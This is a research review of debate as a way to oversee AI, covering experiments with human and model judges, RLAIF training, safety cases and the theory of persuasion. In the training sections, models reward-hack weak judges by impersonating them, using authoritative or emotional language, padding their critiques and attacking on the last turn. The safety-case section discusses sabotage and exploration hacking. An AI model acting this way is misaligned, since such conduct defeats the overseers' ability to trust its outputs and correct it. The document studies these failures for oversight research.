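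The list did not help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done about as well by accepting all of GPT-4's answers without any research.

Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong, though less so than when they were right. Several participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, but it is strong evidence only if the search would probably have exposed an error. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested points were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, so finding no contradiction should have changed people's minds very little.

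An influential 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues was more encouraging. People who could talk to a language model answered questions more accurately than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts and found that on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Participants were most accurate when they sent no messages.

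Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers and the model gets 70% of the rest right. Together they score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 79%, although the person never has to evaluate the model's reasoning. Their advantage over the model alone disappears once the model knows everything the person knows, which is when oversight matters most.

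The transcripts do not prove that people used this strategy, since harder questions would also lead to longer conversations. The strategy also cannot explain the gains on the study's other test, QuALITY, where participants had five minutes per question, too little to read the whole story. Conversation length had no clear relation to accuracy on that test.

Hearing both sides may offer some protection. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, those who talked to a model were right 69% of the time, compared with 73% for those who also saw arguments for both answers. The model alone scored 75%. In a longer version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report that seeing both arguments improved accuracy when the model was wrong.

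### Training against a weaker judge

In *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, a model produces answers, a judge model scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Because this process repeats many times, the model can learn to exploit the judge's systematic errors instead of doing the task well, which is called *reward hacking*.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether an opponent can prevent this. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the judge saw only the model's solution. In the debate version, a critic first argued that the solution was wrong. The same model played both roles, and the critic received whatever share of the reward the solver did not. Kenton and colleagues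 used the true answers only to measure accuracy, except in a third version, where they trained the model on those answers directly.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge sees the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on true answers. More importantly, accuracy in the baseline fell after its peak, while accuracy with a critic stayed near its peak. The judge's scores in the baseline kept rising as accuracy fell, so a developer without true answers could not have known when to stop training. The judge's verdicts also matched the truth less and less in the baseline, but with a critic they remained about as reliable as before for much longer.

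The baseline model learned crude tricks. It called problems flawed, used authoritative language, and inserted comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained an impersonation when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The model received the average of eight judge votes on each solution, but averaging could not remove errors that the judge made every time. Further runs on less data suggested that such tricks carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. Kenton and colleagues think this may be because a judge's weaknesses vary little between problems.

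The comparison is based on three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with true answers. Debate training used a quarter of the learning rate and used only half of each batch to improve solutions. Some of its stability over a given number of steps may therefore come from slower learning.

### When the critic exploits the judge

The critic can also hack the judge. In early runs without a length limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favoured wordy arguments. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton (2026) report that accuracy then collapsed. The team contained the problem by penalising critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. But a critic with 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error.

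Even within the limit, critics quibbled over the wording of problems and used bold type and capital letters. An instruction to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, since critics received more reward for attacking them. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a lying critic in principle, because they keep only the solver after training and mainly care whether the critic's attacks lead to better solutions. But they found the transcripts worrying, because a critic that wins through emphasis may never learn to find subtle flaws.

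When Kenton and colleagues trained critics with true answers, the critics learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well but were slow to learn how to convince the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge verifies the critic's claims.

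Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) got a less reassuring result around the same time. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, they trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on easier mathematics problems, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. Solutions improved more than they did without a critic, but the judge rejected more and more correct ones because the critics had learned to denounce every solution in harsh, emotional language. In a longer format, the critics first agreed that a solution was correct and then attacked it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The solver probably kept improving because training compared several attempts at the same problem and still favored those the judge rejected less often.

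Wells and colleagues blame their protocol, in which the critic gains nothing by being honest and has the last word. DeepMind's main experiment had both features too, so they cannot explain why the results differed. Kenton and colleagues point instead to the difficulty of the task. The Qwen model could solve most of its problems before training, and the solutions were easy to judge from the start, which would leave little to gain except through persuasion.

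Critique length may matter as much. Critics in the Qwen study could write up to 768 tokens (more than 500 words), and DeepMind's critics also took over when they had no limit. DeepMind's results were similar under all three word limits, but neither study compared easier problems with harder ones, so the reason for the difference is uncertain. Wells and colleagues used a single random seed and present their results as an illustration.

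Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating many answers and keeping those the judge scored highest. More rounds of debate made the answers less tailored to the judge's errors, but optimising the critic as well as the solver added almost nothing. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, by contrast, a critic that did not learn alongside the solver was no better than no critic.

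### A safety case and its conditions

In a *safety case*, a developer sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system will be safe where it is to be used. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate and must then defend four claims:

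1. Training has come close to the best possible play for both debaters.
2. Debaters who play this well give wrong answers in at most a small, known fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a set limit while the agent is in use.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The argument depends on several conditions that nobody can yet guarantee. The model must not engage in *exploration hacking*, Buhl and colleagues' term for deliberately avoiding a high-scoring strategy so that training does not reinforce it. They have ideas for detecting this but no reliable method. The argument also requires a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, and people whose judgements reward correct answers reliably enough. The stakes must also be low, meaning that a few bad actions can do only limited harm. In the sketch, the agent works in an offline data centre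 that the company resets after each task.

UK AISI, the government institute behind the sketch, expects good human input to be one of the hardest conditions to meet. Random errors should average out during training, but the company has to limit systematic errors, both in people's judgements and in the model trained to imitate them. The company could check for these errors by comparing human verdicts with known answers in mathematics, but people may have different biases in subjects without known answers. Nobody knows how small the systematic error must be. Buhl and colleagues do not think the sketch supports a strong safety argument with current techniques.

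### Allowing for errors in unknown places

In UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving proposes a protocol that tolerates some systematic error. It assumes that people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions, but nobody has to know which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may mark up to a fraction ε of all questions, and when a person answers a marked question during the debate, he can change the answer to whatever he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that no such set of errors would overturn.

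Suppose 10,000 equally likely questions bear on whether a drug is safe, and ε is 1%, so Bob may change any 100 answers. Alice loses if her case depends on the quality of a single trial, but wins if her evidence is convincing whichever 100 he changes. Requiring this robustness guards against human mistakes. Chen and colleagues require a similar robustness for their spot checks, to guard against a lying prover.

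There might be too many marked questions for Bob to list. Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob before the debate and, as each question comes up, ask the copy whether it is marked, much as in cross-examination. The judge can test the copy on randomly chosen questions to check that it does not mark too many.

Irving leaves open which set of questions the fraction should refer to. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally face, yet trained debaters could steer almost every debate into that 1%. Measuring errors on the questions debaters ask would avoid this problem, but it assumes that people are reliable on questions that may be very strange. A reader of the proposal pointed out that if the set is very broad, all the questions about one topic may make up less than 1% of it. Bob could then change every relevant answer, and Alice would lose even with a good argument.

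The same discussion covered how to choose ε when nobody knows the right answers. One suggestion was to give larger, more expert teams extra time on a sample of questions, which would help only if the teams did not share the original judges' errors. Another was to increase ε until the protocol stopped being useful and then reduce it slightly. That would find the largest error rate at which the protocol is still useful, but people's actual error rate could be higher.

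## How accurate judges are with one advocate or two

An opponent takes at least as many resources as the source it opposes and, as the training experiments showed, may itself exploit the judge. Adding one is worthwhile only if hearing a second, opposed source makes the judge more accurate. Economists studied this question before AI researchers did.

### When rivals bring out the truth

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In their model, the parties can prove what they know, and they can withhold facts but not invent them.

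Suppose a health agency is deciding how much to pay for a drug. Ten trials have measured its effect, six with good results and four with bad ones. The maker presents the six good trials, and an agency that doesn't consider whether any trials are missing pays too much. But if an insurer that wants a low price also has all ten results, it will present the other four. Every trial helps one side or the other, so the agency sees all ten and sets the right price without thinking about anyone's motives.

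Let d* be the decision the listener would make with all the facts, and suppose the parties' disclosures lead to a different decision, d. If one party prefers d* to d and can prove all the facts, that party would do better by presenting them. So if there is such a party for every d other than d*, the parties can settle only on d*.

This requires that for every possible wrong decision, someone prefers the right one and can prove it. Without opposed interests, Milgrom and Roberts found, competition is not generally enough to protect a naive or badly informed listener. If the agency hears from two makers of similar drugs, neither will present a trial showing that all drugs of this type cause harm. A rival who wants the right decision but can't prove it, such as an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument, does not help much either. A shrewd listener who knows what a source wants and what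 it could prove may not need a rival, because the listener can take the source's silence as a sign that the evidence is unfavorable to it.

Debaters, unlike the parties in this model, can also lie. Whether competition still helps is then a matter for experiment.

### Experiments with a hidden text

AI researchers first tested this on reading comprehension. Two debaters who have read a long story from the QuALITY dataset argue for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who hasn't read the whole story chooses between them. The first results came from two 2022 studies by Parrish and colleagues, in which people wrote the arguments, with one turn per side in one study and two in the other. Neither format made judges significantly more accurate.

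In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had more success with longer debates between people. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, where the assigned answer was wrong half the time. Zhang and colleagues note that many of the errors in consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

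Debate did not help when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports better results from language models, achieved by generating several arguments and keeping the most persuasive. With these debates, model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. Human judges' confidence also tracked their accuracy better after a debate than after a consultancy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) shows that training debaters to win raised accuracy further, while training consultants to persuade did not.

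### Why verified quotations help so much

In these experiments, software confirmed that short quotations appeared in the story, so the judge could rely on them as sub-claims checked without effort or error. The dishonest debater can quote selectively but can't invent a passage, and the honest debater can usually find a sentence that supports the right answer. These conditions are close to those of Milgrom and Roberts. By contrast, the checker in *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, the experiment with fictional continents, made mistakes, and having only a few checks made the judge less accurate.

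Hiding the story from the judge also makes debate look good by comparison. Without help, a judge who has not read the story can do little better than guess, so almost any true information improves accuracy.

Neither advantage exists when the judge can see everything but is less able than the debaters. If the debaters disagree about one step in the solution to a hard physics problem, for example, no software can certify that step, so the judge has to assess it with the same limited ability that made help necessary. The judge can also try to solve the problem alone, and may succeed quite often.

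Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested judges on nine tasks, three with an article hidden from the judge and six without. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models of differing ability judged. On the tasks with a hidden article, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, was more accurate with debate than when answering unaided. But the judges were most accurate when they read the article themselves.

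On the text-only tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. GPT-3.5 was more accurate with debate, while Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro were less accurate. The change for Gemini 1.0 Pro could have been chance. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, so as a judge it was no weaker than they were.

Hidden information is realistic to test. Lechner and colleagues, for instance, expect advanced AI to be ahead of people mainly because it knows more. But the tests are unrealistic in how often an authentic quotation can settle the dispute, since a model that has learned something about proteins from millions of examples has no sentence to quote.

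### How the baseline changes the verdict on debate

Researchers have compared debate with a judge who answers alone, a consultant who must defend an assigned answer, and a consultant who chooses which answer to defend. Whether debate appears to work can depend on which of these it is compared with.

Imagine a judge who accepts a consultant's answer 90% of the time when it is right and 70% of the time when it is wrong. The consultant knows the right answer to 80% of questions. The same judge picks the right side in 75% of debates and gets 70% of the questions right alone. If researchers assign the consultant a wrong answer half the time, the judge's accuracy is

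½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.3 = 60%.

If the consultant chooses, it is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%.

| What the judge hears | Right verdicts | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | – |
| Consultant with an assigned answer | 60% | 30% |
| Consultant free to choose | 78% | 30% |
| Debate | 75% | 75% |

Judges are 5 points more accurate with debate than with no help. Debate is 15 points better than consultancy when the consultant is assigned an answer to defend, but 3 points worse when the consultant chooses the answer. The judge is equally gullible in both consultancies, and only the share of wrong answers the consultant argues for differs. A consultant who chooses is closer to how people normally use an AI model, while an assigned one represents the bad case in which the model is wrong as often as it is right.

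The last column matters most if the verdicts are used for training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it. Kenton and colleagues saw roughly this pattern in 2024. Judges believed a consultant that chose its own answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent present, judges rejected far more of the wrong choices but accepted fewer of the right ones. Overall accuracy was about the same in both formats when nothing was hidden, and lower with debate when the article was hidden. Debate beat assigned consultancy on every type of task, but Kenton and colleagues call assigned consultancy a weak baseline.

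### A critic that is free to agree

In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), no model is assigned a side. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem, and a critic based on the same model decides whether to agree with the solution. The two then exchange rebuttals, and a weaker model from the same family judges whether the solution is correct. In consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. In another baseline, the judge sees the solution without any defence. No information is hidden from the judge, and the problems come from programming contests, mathematics competitions and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles.

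The measure is *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge who accepts everything is right 60.8% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

| Problems | Debaters / judge | Debate | Consultancy | Solution alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
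| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.833 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.791 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.729 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.690 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.746 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

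Debate was better than consultancy in five of the eight rows, by 6 to 16 points. The gains in plain accuracy in those rows were smaller, from 2.5 to 10.9 points. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the source of the code and logic results, attributes most of the improvement to judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the three of its rows where debate helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones hardly any more often.

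Debate's result in mathematics is less impressive when compared with the last column. Consultancy made all three judges less accurate there than they were with the bare solution, which accounts for part of debate's lead over consultancy. With gpt-oss, debate only matched the judge's accuracy with the bare solution, and the smallest judge did better without any argument. Debate has a clear lead over this baseline in four rows, not five. The size of its lead over consultancy also depends on the judge's prompt. A simpler prompt improved consultancy on the larger Qwen pair's code problems and cut debate's lead there from 14 points to 7.

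### What the critic and the judge must be able to do

On code and logic, the two pairs that did not benefit had critics that were little or no better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The larger gpt-oss model was slightly worse than its judge, and the weaker Qwen critic was better by less than a point. Both critics were much better at checking solutions than at producing them, but this did not help judges that could check equally well.

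Their judges also tested the critic's objections less often than the others did. In a sample of correct verdicts on code, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates. In the remaining debates it mostly summarised the two sides' claims. The judges that benefited from debate did their own checking at least 88% of the time in both formats.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a judge must be above some threshold of ability for debate to help. Whether a judge passes it depends on more than its ability to solve the problems. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles alone but gained 14 points over consultancy, while Qwen3-4B could solve 52% of the programming problems and gained nothing. The threshold also seems to depend on the subject, since the gpt-oss judge beat its consultancy score in mathematics but not in code. The paper acknowledges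 that, with so few pairs of models, the effects of the critic's advantage and the judge's habits are hard to separate from those of general ability.

Even the better judges may have depended heavily on the critic. The judge in the larger Qwen pair had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The critic's mistakes probably fall on harder questions, which would explain some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge often just endorsed the critic's verdict. That works well when the critic is trying to be right. A reader objected that the format was therefore a "scaffolded grader" and not adversarial debate, and the authors accepted that it was not adversarial. The results show the value of an independent second opinion, but they don't show how much a lying critic could mislead the same judge.

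Rebuttals made almost no difference. On code and logic, wherever debate helped, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues had also found in 2024 that cutting debates from three turns to one had no significant effect. Rebuttals may matter more in training, because an extra one helped a weakened judge when Kenton and colleagues trained models through debate in 2026.

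This finding does not contradict the theory of recursive debate, because in most experiments the debaters argue freely and don't have to narrow the dispute. A second speech may therefore only repeat the first. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine the limits of this format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

### When both debaters are wrong

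Three months before the favourable paper, two of its co-authors, Elasky and Nakasako, reported nearly the opposite result with smaller models. GPT-5-mini argued to a GPT-5-nano judge, and Qwen3-8B to a Qwen3-4B judge. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, tied in four and won in one. Judges who saw the proposed solutions without any arguments usually did at least as well as judges who read a debate.

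The worst results came from a format in which two debaters each proposed a solution and the judge could accept both, one or neither. On programming problems where both GPT-5-mini solutions were wrong, the judge was right 62% of the time after two separate consultancies and 11% after a debate. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who sees two confident debaters answering each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right.

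The debaters here lacked the motive that Milgrom and Roberts require. Elasky and colleagues later abandoned the format because debaters judged only on their own answers have no incentive to engage with each other. Most debate experiments avoid the problem by guaranteeing that one of the two answers is correct, a guarantee that judges don't have in real use.

Debate also usually failed to beat consultancy in the format with one proposer and one critic, so missing motives cannot explain all of its failures. The ability threshold could plausibly explain the rest. Qwen3-4B was the judge in both studies and did not benefit significantly from debate in either. But the later work also changed the tasks and most of the models, so nobody has isolated the cause. On the logic puzzles, debate improved when the GPT-5-mini debaters generated four speeches and used the best one, which gave debate its only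 win, by 5 points.

### Letting the debaters change their minds

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an alternative based on human mediation. Two models look for the *crux*, the premise or step that their disagreement depends on. After each turn, either model may adopt the other's answer. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model then gives the verdict.

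The test used 620 very hard multiple-choice questions on which exactly one model in a pair was right at the start. The pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B. In *double consultancy*, each model argued for its own answer without seeing the other's arguments.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
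| Debate with fixed answers | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Mediated disagreement | 62.1% |
| Always trusting the better model of the pair | 64.6% |

Debate raised the judge's accuracy by 30 points only because it reduced the options to two, one of which was always right. Guessing between them would have scored 50%, and on average the arguments added nothing to that. These judges benefited from having two opposed sources, but debate did worse than double consultancy in eight of the 12 combinations of models and question sets, so having the sources answer each other usually didn't help.

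Mediation beat debate by 13 points on average, largely because it left the judge little to decide. The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. Such a judge offers little protection if both models settle on the wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest, so they tested whether two models can correct each other, not whether a judge can catch a liar. The models corrected each other fairly well, though a developer who knew which model was usually better could have done slightly better by using that model alone.

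The advantage of mediation also depended on the judge. Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 and ranked the judges for the first pair by ability. With the weakest judge, mediation was 6 points better than debate, but with the other two it was about 3 or 4 points worse. This fits the threshold that Elasky and colleagues describe.

### People as judges

Language models are a cheap substitute for human judges, but they may respond differently to debate. Carro and colleagues tested both kinds of judge on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, with Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and consultant. The study hid nothing from the judges. Each human judge gave an answer before and after reading one debate or questioning one consultant. About half began with a mistaken general view of the topic.

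| What people did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioned a consultant with an assigned answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement after a debate is statistically significant, and the debate used no hidden text or verified quotations. This is good evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs. The evidence that it beats consultancy is weaker. The two groups ended 9 points apart, but with only 80 to 90 people in each, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The debate group also started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve. An accuracy of 57.6% is also not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

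People were right more often when they were confident. Among those who read debates alone or as part of a panel, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74% of verdicts given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. A developer could use only the confident verdicts.

Model judges varied much more. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Gemma 3 4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, as one might expect of a judge below the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0% after debates, which could be chance, and from 84.4% to 76.6% after consultancies.

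A lack of ability is a less convincing explanation for Sonnet 4, which was right 85% of the time before it saw any arguments. Assigning sides to the debaters may be part of the reason. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the critic was free to agree or object, so its decision was itself evidence. Carro and colleagues told each debater which answer to defend, so the judge could learn nothing from the side a debater took and had to rely on the arguments alone.

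## Why an honest argument may not persuade every audience

In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, one debater always defended the right answer, yet many people still chose the wrong one after reading the debate. Some may have read carelessly, but an honest argument can also fail to persuade a careful reader. The reader may not understand a rule that the argument relies on, may hold other beliefs that give the evidence a different meaning, or may have seen only a transcript that someone could have faked. The honest debater may also know the answer for reasons it can't put into words.

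### Rules the listener must already follow

Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) is a short dialogue about a listener who grants every premise and still refuses the conclusion. Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept a small piece of geometry:

- A: Two things that each equal a third thing equal each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle each equal a third thing.
- Z: Those two sides equal each other.

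The Tortoise accepts premises A and B, but not the statement "if A and B are true, Z must be true". Achilles asks it to accept that statement too, as C. The Tortoise agrees, then points out that concluding Z now depends on a further statement, "if A, B and C are true, Z must be true". Achilles adds this as D, and the same thing happens again. Months later he has written down about a thousand steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

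Platonic Realms' *Carroll's Paradox* draws the usual lesson that premises prove nothing without rules of inference. The Tortoise lacks *modus ponens*, the rule that lets us conclude Q from "P" and "if P, then Q". Writing the rule down as another premise doesn't help, because the listener would then need a rule for using that premise. Nobody published a reply in Carroll's lifetime, according to Abeles and Moktefi's 2017 introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, but philosophers of logic now regard the dialogue as a classic.

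Eliezer Yudkowsky's *No Universally Compelling Arguments* claims that for any argument, some possible mind rejects it. Accepting an argument is a physical event in a brain or a computer. If a machine registers agreement when one of its transistors outputs +3 volts, an engineer could build a nearly identical machine whose transistor outputs −3 volts at the same moment, so that it does not register agreement. Whether an argument compels agreement therefore depends on the mind that processes it.

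Critics agree that no argument would persuade every possible mind, but consider this beside the point. People who call a mathematical proof universally compelling mean that it would convince any reasonable person who followed it, not a deranged mind or a pocket calculator. AI developers also do not pick their systems at random from all possible minds. Yudkowsky allows that some arguments might persuade every neurologically intact human. The critics' objection is weaker for disputes about goals, because two good reasoners can agree on all the facts and still want different things.

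Judges who can't be persuaded by any argument matter little for these protocols. Completeness guarantees that an honest prover can convince a particular judge of a true claim, and the designers choose that judge. The proof checker Lean, for example, has modus ponens built in, so a prover never has to argue for the rule. With human judges, it is more useful to ask how far reasonable people will agree.

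In *The Problem of Evil*, reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Peter van Inwagen imagines a debate before highly intelligent agnostics who have unlimited time and no leaning towards either side. An argument succeeds if it would convince them, while the opponent only has to get a verdict of "not proven". Van Inwagen concludes that no argument for a substantive philosophical claim meets this standard, since philosophers have debated the best-known arguments at length without reaching agreement.

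The reviewer doubts that anyone is as neutral as these agnostics, and adds that an argument might make them think a claim much more likely without making them believe it. Van Inwagen would count that argument as a failure, but a judge who reported a probability instead of a verdict would record the change. *Are There any Successful Philosophical Arguments?* objects to van Inwagen's standard and also denies that disagreement among real philosophers shows that no argument meets it. The second objection seems right to the extent that real philosophers start with opinions of their own, since their disagreement may then reflect those opinions and not the quality of the arguments.

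### How the same evidence can move people apart

Starting beliefs can matter a great deal even when everyone reasons correctly. In an example from Yudkowsky, someone has drawn four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. A reasoner who began by thinking that every proportion of red balls was equally likely would correctly give the next ball a 5/7 chance of being red. Another reasoner, who knows that the barrel started with six red and six white balls and that nobody is putting them back, would correctly give it a 2/7 chance, since two of the remaining seven are red.

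Two people can even start with the same opinion and move in opposite directions. Suppose an inspector passes a building as sound. Maria and Tom both thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance that it was. They also agree on how inspectors behave:

- An honest inspector passes 90% of sound buildings and 10% of unsound ones.
- A corrupt inspector passes 40% of sound buildings and 80% of unsound ones, because owners of unsound buildings are more likely to pay a bribe.

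They disagree only about this inspector. Maria thinks there is a 90% chance that the inspector is honest, and Tom thinks there is a 10% chance. For Maria, the chances of a pass are

- if the building is sound: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85
- if it is unsound: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17.

By Bayes' rule, her probability that the building is sound rises to 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.17), or 83%. Tom puts the chance of a pass at 0.45 if the building is sound and 0.73 if it isn't, so his probability falls to 38%. For anyone who gives the inspector less than a one in three chance of being honest, a pass is evidence that the building is unsound. Neither has made a mistake, so their disagreement differs from the confirmation bias that Recchia and colleagues studied.

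The pass lowers Maria's trust in the inspector only from 90% to 88%, and Tom's only from 10% to 8%. Evidence about the inspector would change their trust much more. Suppose surveyors they both trust tell them that the inspector failed three other buildings that were unsound. An honest inspector fails an unsound building 90% of the time and a corrupt inspector does so 20% of the time, so each case multiplies the odds that the inspector is honest by 4.5.

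| | Initial trust in the inspector | Building sound, before the pass | After the pass | After the pass and the three cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 90% | 50% | 83% | 90% |
| Tom | 10% | 50% | 38% | 84% |

Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, in *Change My View*, argue that persuasion often depends on agreement about such intermediate beliefs. In their model, evidence bears on an intermediate claim M, such as "the source is reliable", and M bears on the claim in dispute, P. After seeing the evidence, two listeners differ about P by

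[Pr(P | M) − Pr(P | not M)] × (their difference about M).

If P is 50 percentage points more likely when the source is reliable, and the listeners are 40 points apart on whether it is, they will be 20 points apart on P. In this model, which is simpler than the inspector example, both listeners always move in the same direction. Narrowing the initial gap about M does not always shrink the final gap about P, although Freeborn and colleagues claim that it must, and in proportion. The final gap shrinks if one listener's view of M moves towards the other's and the other's doesn't change, but if both views change, a smaller initial gap can lead to a larger final one.

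At a US Senate hearing in September 2018, Christine Blasey Ford and the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh gave incompatible accounts. Before the hearing, 42% of people told pollsters they were unsure whom to believe. Days later, only 22% were unsure, while 73% of Democrats believed Ford and 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. These figures fit rational divergence and simple party loyalty equally well.

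### Changed minds on Reddit

In a larger test, Freeborn and colleagues analysed 3,051 debates from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. Users award a "delta" to replies that change their minds. The researchers used language models to classify replies by rhetorical strategy, then ran a regression to test which strategies were associated with a delta, controlling for a separate model's forecast from the text of the conversation. The coefficients show the direction and relative strength of each association, not changes in probability.

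| What the reply did | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Conceded a point or compromised | +0.86 |
| Showed empathy | +0.39 |
| Appealed to credibility | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Used logic and evidence | −0.16 |
| Challenged assumptions | −0.37 |
| Deflected | −0.48 |

In one debate, the original poster argued that a well-paid but unpleasant job is better than an enjoyable one that pays less. A reply that began by criticising the poster's reasoning failed. Another reply agreed that going from $25,000 to $70,000 would probably make a person happier even in a dull job, then argued that money matters less once someone is comfortable. That conversation ended in a delta, which marks a changed view. Freeborn and colleagues think the concession worked because it gave both sides a shared belief that the rest of the argument could build on.

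They inferred this agreement on intermediate beliefs from the strategies and did not measure anyone's beliefs. Concessions may be mere politeness. They may also be more common in long replies and on topics where people change their minds easily, but the analysis did not control for either. The negative result for logic and evidence is especially doubtful, because the labels may record whether a reply mentioned evidence, not whether it used that evidence well.

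A delta also shows that someone changed their mind, but not that their new view is more accurate. A dishonest debater can concede a harmless point as easily as an honest debater can, so a judge should not treat a conciliatory tone as evidence. The inspector example suggests that debating the intermediate belief itself is a safer remedy. In recursive debate, "this inspector is honest" can become a sub-claim, and the debaters can show the judge the three earlier cases.

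This works only if the chain ends in something the judge already trusts. If Tom thinks the surveyors are corrupt too, their findings may make him more suspicious. A reader of the post by Barnes and Christiano argued that most lasting disputes are like this. People with different worldviews hold beliefs that support each other, so when an opponent exposes a problem with one belief, they use the others to explain it away. Comparing proofs step by step would not reconcile them. This view seems too pessimistic for disputes about a building, where both sides usually accept some of the same measurements, but more plausible for disputes about religion or politics.

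### Proofs that convince only the person who took part

Maria and Tom received the same evidence, but someone who reads a transcript may have much weaker evidence than the person who took part in the exchange, even if the transcript is complete and accurate. Cryptographers use this in *zero-knowledge proofs*, which convince a verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

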